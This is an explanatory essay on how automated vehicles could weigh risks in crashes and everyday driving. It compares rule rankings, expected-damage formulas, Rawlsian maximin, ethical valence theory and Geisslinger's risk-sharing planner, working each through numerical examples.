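Rulebooks partly address Goodall's worry that the list of rules would never end. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200 would cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals. In a new situation, the car can still pick the trajectory that breaks the rules least, although its choice may be poor if no rule covers what matters.

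A strict ranking works badly for trade-offs, however. If giving a cyclist 1.5 metres of space ranks above making progress, the car will follow her for an hour rather than pass at 1.45 metres. If progress ranks higher, the car will pass at 20 centimetres to save a second, unless another rule prevents it. Most people want a compromise in which a long enough delay justifies a slightly closer pass.

Censi and colleagues offer a way to get this by allowing rules of equal rank to be merged into one, for example by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. In a test with a lane change near a junction, altering one of these numbers changed the car's path. But the merged rule is a weighted sum, like those in ordinary cost functions. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning the minimum distance to keep from obstacles from data, so that the car fits in with the local driving culture, which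 may include passing cyclists too closely.

### Constraints, costs and a 1% chance

Chris Gerdes and his Stanford colleague Sarah Thornton proposed in 2015 to build rules of this kind into the mathematics that steers the car, and Thornton and others developed the approach in 2017. The controller repeatedly searches for the steering and braking that incur the lowest penalty while satisfying a set of constraints. The constraints work like duties, as Mosaic's gate does, while the controller weighs the penalties against each other.

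Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every constraint, so engineers usually let the car break one and take a penalty. Suppose the car should leave a cyclist 1.5 metres, and waiting behind her carries a penalty of 10 points. A pass at 1.2 metres falls 0.3 metres short. If the penalty is 100 points per missing metre, the pass gets 30 points and the car waits, but at 20 points per metre the pass gets 6 and the car overtakes. A constraint with a penalty is therefore weighed against other goals, and it works like a duty only if the penalty is very high.

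Gerdes and Thornton propose that cars put avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall counters that a car with such a ranking might take reckless risks. If it were about to hit another vehicle, it could brake and have a minor collision, or accelerate and have a 1% chance of getting clear. Braking would certainly break the rule against hitting vehicles, so a car programmed only to follow that rule would accelerate.

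One possible reply draws on the graded rules of Censi and colleagues. For collisions with people, they propose measuring the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies, and a planner could multiply this energy by the probability of the crash. Suppose a crash at 10 km/h is certain if the car brakes, and a crash at 60 km/h is 99% likely if it accelerates. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the result for accelerating is about 36 times higher, and the car brakes.

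This removes the gamble within a single rule but not between rules. If harm to pedestrians always ranks above harm to people in vehicles, a car would accept a 10% chance of killing another driver to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising a pedestrian. Engineers could program it to ignore differences below a certain size, or set a maximum acceptable risk for each person. Both fixes are sensible, but engineers would have to choose a number that the ranking doesn't provide.

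### Brake and stay in lane

A much simpler rule is that a car facing a crash should brake and stay in its lane, and swerve only if this endangers nobody else. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends this rule with a series of imagined cases. In one, seven adults are waiting to cross a road, and six run out. The woman in front gets safely past the middle, but the five behind her are still in the path of a car that can't stop. The seventh person has stayed on the pavement. The car could avoid the five by swerving one way and hitting the woman, or the other way and hitting the person on the pavement.

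Lawlor thinks the car should do neither. Few people would want it to drive onto the pavement, and he thinks the woman who crossed in time deserves the same protection. If cars swerved to save the larger number, the bad judgement of the five people who followed her could get her killed.

His rule depends on where people are rather than on who deserves protection, because a car can't reliably tell an adult who ran into the road from a child, or from someone the wind blew there. Anyone who is somewhere they are allowed to be is in a "safe space", and a car may not put them at risk to reduce casualties elsewhere. The car's own passengers are in a safe space too, so it shouldn't drive off a cliff to save people who ran in front of it. But the car has no duty to make safe spaces as safe as possible, for instance by ramming another car that is heading for the pavement.

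The rule is attractive because it makes cars predictable, so a careful pedestrian can keep herself fairly safe whatever the people around her do. But following it can lead to more expected deaths. In Lawlor's hardest case, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, each passenger has a 36% chance of dying. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1% chance of dying. Staying in the lane means 1.8 expected deaths, compared with 0.01 for swerving, but Lawlor still says the car shouldn't swerve. He compares swerving to a doctor saving five people by performing a procedure on a healthy patient without his consent, with a 1% chance of killing him.

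The comparison is less convincing than the pavement case. Most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, and would be safer overall if cars swerved when the ratio was as lopsided as 180 to 1. Lawlor replies that some unusually careful people might be worse off, and that it can be rational to accept a moral limit that goes against one's own interest. Both points are fair, but a ratio that large is a strong reason to swerve.

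Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, reaches a similar rule for engineering reasons. He argues that swerving is justified only if the car can predict the result well enough, and that other road users can behave unpredictably or go undetected. Leaving the road adds the risks of poor grip, hidden obstacles and rolling over. Until cars can handle this uncertainty, he wants braking to be the default. His argument becomes weaker as prediction improves, whereas Lawlor's would apply even if the car knew all the probabilities.

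Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation No. 157, which allows a car to evade only if:

- this is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for others;
- it won't hit anyone in its predicted path;
- it won't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

The exception for safe swerves matters most at high speed. In the earlier example, a car doing 100 km/h with an obstacle 40 metres ahead can steer around it, but would hit it at about 61 km/h if it only braked. If the next lane is certainly empty, Lawlor and Hölzer would both let the car steer. In practice, the car might calculate only a 99.9% chance that the lane is empty. Lawlor allows swerving when the risk to others is negligible and says that a 1% risk is far too high, but he doesn't say where the limit lies.

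Braking can also endanger people in the car behind. Lawlor answers that every driver is responsible for leaving enough space for the car in front to stop. That is a good reason to blame the driver behind, but that driver's passengers could still be hurt.

Braking in lane is still a good default in an emergency. It is easy to program, test and explain, and it doesn't require the car to compare people's lives. But it applies only once a crash is close. In Santa Monica, the Waymo braked as the default requires and still hit the girl. A rule about braking can't determine how fast the car should have been going near a school.

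Lawlor's principle could in theory also apply to overtaking, because a cyclist riding in her own lane is in a safe space too. A car that overtakes her puts her at some risk only to save its passengers time. If the car may impose only negligible risks on her, engineers need a threshold for negligible risk, somewhere between zero and the 1% that Lawlor rules out. A risk limit for each manoeuvre would also miss small risks that add up across a fleet, such as the extra collisions with small cars when automated cars edge away from trucks.

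## Should the vehicle simply minimise expected damage?

Fixed rules work badly when a car has to compare a small chance of serious harm with a near-certain delay. A car could instead add up all the harm it expects from each trajectory and pick the one with the smallest total. In his paper on crashes, Goodall gives a simple formula for this:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of a trajectory's possible outcomes, $s(x)$ is the severity of outcome $x$, and $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of $x$ if the car takes that trajectory. Goodall thinks the probabilities are among the hardest parts technically, and that severity is the hardest part morally because measuring it means putting death, injury and property damage on one scale.

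### The bus on the bridge

In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. Going off the bridge guarantees a severe crash, and hitting the bus head-on causes a moderate one. If the car tries to squeeze past and the bus doesn't return to its lane in time, the bus strikes one corner of the car, which is more dangerous than a full frontal collision. Goodall gives no numbers, so the ones in the table are invented.

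| Option | Severity of the crash | Probability of the crash | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 46 | 85% | **39.1** |

The car squeezes past. If the corner crash is given a severity of 50 instead of 46, squeezing past scores 42.5 and the car hits the bus. The choice changes at a severity of about 47, although the situation on the bridge is the same.

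An error in the probability could also change the car's choice. With a severity of 46, the car hits the bus if the chance of a corner crash is above 87%. Engineers can reduce that error by collecting more data. Data can also show how often corner crashes kill people or break their legs, but somebody still has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

### Where the numbers come from

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a Google patent, applies the same arithmetic to an everyday situation. An automated car has stopped behind a large truck that partly blocks its view of a traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, but this carries some small risks. The patent gives example values for each thing that could go wrong.

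| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
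| The car can't make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties for changing lanes add up to 58 points if the car needs to turn right and 8 if it doesn't. Changing lanes also raises the car's chance of reading the light correctly from 60% to 90%. Complete knowledge of the light is worth 100 points, so this gain is worth 30. The car therefore changes lanes if it is going straight on and stays behind the truck if it needs to turn right.

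On this scale, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as missing 2,000 right turns. A car that used the same values elsewhere would take up to a 1 in 2,000 risk of hitting a pedestrian to avoid missing one turn. These values are only examples, and nothing shows that any car uses them, though Waymo received a later patent with the same title and inventors in 2022.

Governments have more carefully researched numbers because they have to decide how much to spend on safer roads. The main one is the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department keeps up to date, puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025. Goodall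 cites the 2014 figure of $9.4 million.

Most of the evidence behind these figures comes from studies of how much more employers have to pay people to do riskier jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) averages nine such studies, whose estimates ranged from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars. The workers received extra pay for the risks they took, but a cyclist receives nothing when a car passes her closely. The figure may therefore indicate how much people mind such a risk, but it doesn't show that she has accepted it.

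Injuries count as fractions of a death. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, uses 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one, 0.105 for a serious one, 0.266 for a severe one and 0.593 for a critical one. It values a serious injury at about $1.5 million. On this scale, ten serious injuries or 334 minor ones outweigh one death. Goodall's proposed rule that injuries are preferable to death doesn't settle whether a car should accept one death to avoid that many injuries.

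The patent's example puts a very high price on convenience by official standards. If hitting a pedestrian were as bad as a death, the example would put the cost of a missed turn at $7,100. American guidance from 2015, which Goodall also cites, valued travel time at $13.30 per person per hour, so a three-minute detour would cost a passenger less than a dollar.

### Why the value is not a price for a person

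The U.S. Department of Transportation says that the value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, applies to reductions in risk and not to "life as such". It doesn't entitle anyone to kill a particular person by paying that amount. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death wouldn't usually agree to die for $10 million. The department assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to risk, but says that this no longer holds when the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income. Goodall adds that most people don't consult the figure when they decide whether to rescue trapped miners.

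This is a bigger problem on the bridge, where somebody may be very likely to die, than in ordinary driving, where the risks are tiny. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. But the adjustment would have to leave small risks unchanged. If a planner squared every probability, a 1 in 100 million risk of death that a fleet took 10 billion times would count as a millionth of a death instead of 100.

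### A definite answer, open to inspection

The formula's main advantage is that it always gives a result. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and a car that then stops on a fast road may cause a crash. Goodall's example is a robot in one of Asimov's stories that gets stuck because its orders conflict with its duty to protect itself. A car that compares total expected damage can at worst face a tie between options. It also wouldn't accelerate towards another vehicle for a 1% chance of getting clear, because the likely severe crash would make the total too high.

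With the official values, the formula can give a limit on the added risk of passing a cyclist. At $13.30 an hour, a ten-second wait costs a lone passenger 3.7 cents. At $9.4 million per death, a 1 in 250 million chance of killing the cyclist costs the same. If injuries are ignored, the car should pass only if the added risk is below that limit. Where the law sets a minimum distance for passing cyclists, the car must also keep that distance, however small the calculated risk.

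Other people can also check the calculation. After a crash, investigators could ask for the severities and probabilities the car used and work out why it chose its trajectory. If the public thinks the car gives too much weight to saving a few seconds, the company can reduce that weight. But this requires the planner to calculate explicit scores, and an end-to-end neural network may not do so.

### Who the car would hit

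Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider would probably suffer less, so a car that minimises expected damage would hit him. Goodall describes similar choices between vehicles. A car that measures damage in dollars would hit the cheaper vehicle, and if injuries were likely, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. He expects many people to find this unfair, because the car would choose to hit those who paid for safety.

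A milder version could occur in everyday traffic if a car passing between a cyclist with a helmet and one without left the helmeted cyclist slightly less room to reduce the expected harm. Helmets would probably still be worth wearing. If a collision causes harm of 0.4 with a helmet and 0.6 without, a helmet makes its wearer safer unless cars hit cyclists with helmets more than one and a half times as often as those without. But careful cyclists would lose some of their protection for the benefit of less careful ones.

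Engineers can prevent this by leaving helmets out of the calculation and accepting slightly more harm in total. The extra harm seems justified for the sake of fairness, but the formula doesn't account for fairness.

Information about people's bodies raises the same problem. Goodall quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans's summary of American crash data. When two identical vehicles collide, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could detect these differences and was programmed to minimise deaths would steer towards sober young men.

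If the car counted years of life instead, it might do the opposite. Suppose the 20-year-old has 60 years left and the 70-year-old has 15. Although the older driver is three times as likely to die, hitting him would take fewer years of life on average, so the car would hit him. Germany's law on driverless vehicles forbids both calculations when a car can't avoid endangering someone.

U.S. federal agencies have disagreed about whether age should count. The Department of Transportation uses one value for everyone, whatever their age or income, and asks analysts to note separately when a measure particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value for people under 18 at twice the adult figure. It withdrew that policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

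The most important objection for ordinary driving is that a total doesn't take into account who benefits. With one passenger, the highest acceptable chance of killing the cyclist while passing her was 1 in 250 million. With four passengers, waiting delays four people instead of one, so the limit rises to about 1 in 64 million. The cyclist has to accept four times the risk because more people are in the car, although she gains nothing from the trip. Leaving out her age or helmet doesn't solve this, and neither does better crash data. The lane shift away from trucks has the same fault, since it lowers the total while increasing the risk to the people in the small car.

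In the first phase of Goodall's plan, cars would minimise damage within limits set by agreed rules. He concluded that neither rules nor minimising total damage is enough alone.

### Protecting the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed that vehicles protect whoever would be worst off, rather than minimise total expected damage. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) draws on John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Leben assumes that self-interested people in that position would use "maximin", which means making the worst outcome as good as possible.

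The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then picks the action whose lowest probability is highest. If actions tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on. If all the probabilities are equal, it chooses at random.

On the bridge, suppose the severities are percentage chances of death, with one passenger in the car and only a driver in the bus. The same totals as before can be divided between them like this:

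| Option | Car passenger's chance of dying | Bus driver's chance of dying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge | 70% | 0% | 70 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 30% | 10% | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 34% | 5.1% | 39.1 |

The passenger is worst off whatever the car does, and she is most likely to survive if it hits the bus. Leben's algorithm therefore steers the car into the bus, while Goodall's formula has it squeeze past. The difference is greater if the bus carries ten people, each facing the bus driver's risk. The totals become 70 for leaving the bridge, 130 for hitting the bus and 85 for squeezing past, so Goodall's formula sends the car off the bridge. Leben's algorithm still steers it into the bus, and would do so with 50 people aboard. Compared with squeezing past, that would add about 2.5 expected deaths in the bus to improve the passenger's chance of survival by four percentage points.

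Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives a similar example. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall and leave its passenger with a 1% chance. Whichever it does, the others have a 99% chance. Leben's algorithm makes the car brake, because the lowest chance of survival is then 5% rather than 1%, even though this means 3.8 expected deaths instead of 1.0.

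Leben replies that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if a car follows it consistently, and that people who really didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin. The example makes the second reply hard to accept. A person with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24% chance of survival if the car braked and 79% if it swerved, so she would want it to swerve out of self-interest alone.

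Rawls might have agreed with her. According to *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, he rejected the view that maximin is rational for choices under risk, where the probabilities are known. Leben's car works entirely with estimated probabilities. Keeling (2018) also rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He doubts that a probability of survival is one of Rawls's "primary goods", which are things such as rights and income that people want whatever their plans. He also points out that the tie-breaking steps make the algorithm a version of "leximin", which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off, and so on.

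A coin toss would be better for the worst-off person in the pedestrian example. Before the toss, the passenger would have a 50% chance of survival and each pedestrian 52%, so the lowest chance would be 50% instead of 5%. Leben's algorithm excludes this option because it randomises only to break ties. In three experiments by Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026), participants strongly supported a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians equal chances when a car must choose between saving one person and saving many.

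Maximin doesn't solve the helmet problem either. The rider without a helmet has the lower chance of survival, so the algorithm protects him and hits the rider with a helmet. Leben thinks this gives people only a weak incentive to take fewer precautions, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in all other crashes.

He designed the algorithm for crash dilemmas, and it would fail in everyday driving. It counts only survival, so saving time could never justify even the smallest extra risk to the cyclist. The car would stay behind her indefinitely, or not set off at all.

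### Claims of different strength

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Katherine Evans and her co-authors propose a more flexible approach called ethical valence theory. Every road user has a claim to safety that the car should try to satisfy. A claim is stronger if the person would be hurt more, so a pedestrian's claim may outweigh a passenger's. Each person also has a "valence", an extra weight for features that the public thinks should matter, such as being a child. Engineers then choose a "profile", a rule for what the car does when it can't satisfy every claim.

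One profile, the risk-averse altruist, protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the car's passenger at severe risk. Suppose the people in the bus have the higher valence. Leaving the bridge is best for them, but it gives the passenger a 70% chance of dying. Squeezing past is next best for them and gives her a 34% chance, which most people would also call severe. The car squeezes past if engineers set the limit for severe risk at 50%, but hits the bus if they set it at 33%.

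Another profile multiplies each person's expected harm by their valence and adds up the results. If the driver is the only person on the bus, the car hits the bus when the passenger's valence is more than about 1.2 times the bus driver's. The paper allows valences to reflect liability, which could weaken the claim of a bus driver in the wrong lane, although the other people on the bus did nothing wrong. A third profile resembles Leben's algorithm but also requires the car to obey traffic law and keep uninvolved people out of danger.

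The table compares the main rules on the bridge, using the same invented risks.

| Rule | Only a driver in the bus | Ten people in the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | Squeeze past | Leave the bridge |
| Leben's algorithm | Hit the bus | Hit the bus |
| Valences: passenger counts 1.5 times | Hit the bus | Squeeze past |
| Valences: people in the bus count 1.5 times | Squeeze past | Leave the bridge |
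| Risk-averse altruist, 50% limit | Squeeze past | Squeeze past |

Valence theory can produce every answer in the table, depending on the weights and limits people choose. Evans and colleagues see this as a strength, because they want people to make the moral choices and revise them as public expectations change. But the theory therefore can't show whether a choice is right. Some possible criteria are also troubling. Evans and colleagues mention age groups and genders, neither of which a German carmaker could use to choose between people in an unavoidable crash.

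According to the paper, a car in normal driving can usually satisfy everyone's claim to safety and harm nobody. This overlooks the small risks in every close pass, although the paper's planning formula accounts for them by multiplying the penalty for getting close to someone by a weight that depends on the valences. Suppose the penalty is 6 points for closing in on a cyclist and 8 for waiting behind her. With a weight of 1, the car passes her. With a weight of 1.5, the penalty for passing rises to 9 points and the car waits.

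Unlike Leben's algorithm, this lets a car give the cyclist extra protection and still overtake her eventually. Later planners have combined several such principles. Evans and colleagues suggest calibrating the crash weights on standard cases where people have specified the desired result. The same method could set the weight for the cyclist if people can first agree how long a car should wait behind her.

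## How can a planner share risk fairly?

If a planner minimises total harm, enough passengers in a hurry can outweigh the risk to a cyclist. If it protects only whoever would be worst off, it may never overtake her. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in one cost function so that each limits the others. They designed their planner to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group, and they published the code. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a corrected formula and further tests.

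### Estimating each person's risk

The planner generates two-second trajectories, each with a different combination of sideways shift and target speed. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.

The planner first estimates the probability of a collision. Its neural network forecasts where each road user might be at each moment, and the planner calculates how much of that forecast overlaps the space its own car would occupy. If 0.2% of the forecast for the cyclist falls inside the car's outline, the probability of hitting her at that moment is 0.2%. This estimate leaves out errors in detecting people or steering the car, and it depends heavily on the network. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who used the same network, found that it often made physically impossible forecasts and was overconfident about the first moments.

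The harm depends largely on how much the collision changes each party's speed. When A and B collide at relative speed $u$, the change for A is its share of $u$, which is smaller the heavier A is:

$$u=\sqrt{v_B^2+v_A^2-2\cos(\alpha)\,v_Bv_A}\,,\qquad \Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,u}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here $m$ stands for mass, $v$ for speed and $\alpha$ for the angle of the collision. This is why a cyclist hit from behind bears nearly all the risk. Another formula turns the speed change into harm:

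$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from American crash records. One set applies to people inside vehicles and another to people without that protection, so the same speed change gives a higher estimated harm for a cyclist than for a driver. The last constant accounts for which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

$H$ is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. Multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the chance that the person suffers such an injury. The planner uses the highest value along the trajectory as that person's risk. A serious injury and a death have the same value on this scale. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but giving them the same value is also a moral judgement. On the official American scale, a serious injury counts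 as about a tenth of a death.

The crash records were also biased. An impact on the driver's side looked worse than the same impact on the passenger side because the passenger seat is more often empty. This would have given a planner a reason to hit other cars on the passenger side, so the researchers made the model symmetrical.

### A limit on risk

The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels, from best to worst: valid trajectories, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, those that lead to a collision, and those that the car physically cannot follow. It chooses only from the best level that contains any trajectories.

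Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the planner penalizes driving far below the target speed more than it penalizes the risk. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, the planner rules out overtaking and the car stays behind. This requires no specific rule about scooters or passing distances. But the planner has to look far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking.

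A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre still lets small risks add up across a fleet. If vehicles made 10 billion passes just under this limit, they would seriously injure about 1,000 people. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should set the limit, and they suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication of where it should be.

### Four principles in one formula

In the sum by which the planner scores valid trajectories, the risk cost combines four quantities. With $n$ people, where person $i$ has risk $R_i$ and possible harm $H_i$, these are:

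$$\text{Mean risk:}\quad J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

$$\text{Inequality:}\quad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|$$

$$\text{Greatest harm:}\quad J_M=\left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

$$\text{Responsibility:}\quad J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$$

Inequality is the average difference in risk between two people. Greatest harm is a version of maximin that ignores how likely the harm is. Harm values are usually much larger than risks, so the exponent $\gamma$ shrinks them to a similar size.

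Geisslinger explains with simple examples why no single principle is enough. In one, the first of two options is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm. The second gives one of them a 10% chance of slight harm and leaves the other safe. Equality alone favours the first option because both people face the same risk.

Responsibility lowers the weight of a person's risk. The factor $r_i$ is 0 for someone who is not responsible for the danger and always stays below 1. It can rise if someone breaks a traffic rule or could have avoided the collision more easily, as when one car runs into the back of another. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small value because their vehicles add more danger to traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values open and acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

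The full risk cost, as the dissertation gives it, is

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight. The preprint of the 2023 paper has a misprint in the last term, with $J_B$ where the text means $J_R$, and it doesn't divide that term by $n$. The division matters. Without it, when three people are involved, the mean and responsibility terms together would reward the car for increasing the risk to anyone with a responsibility above one third. The corrected version of these two terms can reduce how much a person's risk counts but never turn it into a benefit.

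### Passing close, passing wide or waiting

Suppose a car with one passenger is behind a cyclist, and another car is approaching. The table gives invented risks, in serious injuries per 10,000 manoeuvres. They are much higher than in ordinary traffic to keep the numbers readable.

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Mean risk | Inequality | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
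| Pass wide | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Passing close has a lower mean risk than passing wide, and its worst possible harm is less severe because it avoids a possible head-on collision. Passing wide shares the risk much more equally.

If all the weights are 1 and nobody is responsible for the danger, the choice between the two passes depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 20, passing close gets 15.0 penalty points and passing wide gets 15.3, so the planner passes close. With an exponent of 21, passing wide gets 12.9, so the planner passes wide. Geisslinger describes the exponent as an empirical factor that brings the harm term into the same range as the others, but here it determines whether the cyclist's risk is 15 or 6.

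The harm term also does not shrink when collisions become less likely. If all the risks in the table were a hundred times smaller, a planner with an exponent of 21 would go back to passing close, even though each person's share of the risk would be unchanged. An exponent that suits dangerous situations could therefore let greatest harm dominate in everyday driving, where the risks are tiny.

Responsibility can change the result too. If the cyclist had drifted out of her lane and the planner gave her a responsibility of 0.8, the penalty would be 11.0 points for passing close and 11.3 for passing wide, even with the exponent of 21.

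Waiting is safer than passing wide for all three people, and costs only 2.3 points before any penalty for delay. Suppose that each second of delay adds one point. With the exponent of 21 and no responsibility, the car would wait if passing saved ten seconds and pass wide if it saved eleven. (The real planner doesn't calculate the whole delay. It penalises driving below the target speed.)

That value for time would be far too high. Passing wide causes 17 more serious injuries per 10,000 manoeuvres than waiting. At the official American value of about $1.5 million per serious injury, each wide pass causes about $2,550 of expected harm to save a passenger eleven seconds, worth about 4 cents. Engineers could give time a lower value, or set a maximum acceptable risk of 5 in 10,000, which would rule out both passes. The four principles cover how to divide risk among people, but not how much risk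 to accept to save a second.

### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which didn't consider risk at all. They gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the other traffic followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

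They looked mainly at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone, compared with the standard planner. The car faced a similar risk under the fair planner and the selfish one, but vulnerable road users faced much less under the fair one.

For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which 247 people chose between different ways of dividing risk. The average weights were 0.53 for mean risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions on the 0-to-1 scale, including results for planners that used only one principle.

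| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three principles, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Mean risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Combining the principles reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% compared with the selfish planner. Harm rose by 0.51 in the planner's own car and by 1.07 in other vehicles, so about two thirds of the added harm fell on other motorists, who gained nothing from the car's trip.

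The combination did barely better than mean risk alone, causing 0.08 less harm to vulnerable road users but 0.31 more in total. Considering only equality protected vulnerable road users best, but caused much more harm to the car's own passengers. Considering only the greatest harm was almost as bad as ignoring risk. Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by 46%. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the simulations produced few collisions.

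Adding a maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 1 in a million gave a higher total of 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, where a car that slows down or stops can get hit because other traffic never reacts to it.

The scenarios don't represent ordinary driving, because many were deliberately difficult. In a 2023 competition that used this type of scenario, the winning planners solved only 36% to 50%. Real drivers, unlike those in the scenarios, would also brake for a car in front of them. The results therefore show that the principles can shift harm between groups in the intended direction, but not how much they would shift it on a real road.

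Geisslinger also found that the planners' trajectories usually looked almost the same in any single scenario, even though total harm differed. So someone watching one car pass one cyclist could hardly tell whether its planner was fair or selfish.

The added calculations more than doubled the planning time per trajectory, but nearly all of that time was spent estimating risks, and only about 0.1% weighing the principles. Geisslinger didn't test the planner in a real vehicle for the dissertation. The university, TUM, planned street tests with its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van with a safety driver.

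### Are these the right principles?

Within months, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who defend dilemmas as a "laboratory of the mind", criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the two object that some of its principles are taken out of context and may directly oppose each other. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* that the critics find it unclear how such planners select their principles, resolve conflicts and match what the law and society expect.

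The objection about context is strongest against the greatest-harm term. Rawls was concerned with how a whole society treats its worst-off members. The planner's term is based on the worst injury in one possible collision, however unlikely, and may leave out the person who faces the highest risk. In the example, it favours the close pass, which gives the cyclist by far the highest risk of anyone.

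Geisslinger and colleagues combine principles so that one can correct another, so conflict between them isn't a fault in itself. But the equality term can also favour a manoeuvre that is riskier for everyone, which philosophers call the levelling-down problem. In the table of three manoeuvres, inequality is lower for passing wide than for waiting, although waiting is safer for everyone.

The full formula can have the same problem. Suppose a trajectory slightly increases the risk to the safest person and changes nothing for anybody else. If her risk rises by $\delta$, mean risk rises by $\delta/n$, but inequality falls by $2\delta/n$. Leaving responsibility aside, the change in cost is

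$$\frac{\delta}{n}\,(w_B-2w_E)$$

If equality has more than half the weight of mean risk, endangering someone without helping anyone improves a trajectory's score, so the planner prefers it. The equal weights in the 2023 test have this effect, but the survey weights don't, because the weight on equality (0.12) is less than half the weight on mean risk (0.53). Engineers could prevent the problem by keeping the weight on equality low, or by first discarding any trajectory that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody.

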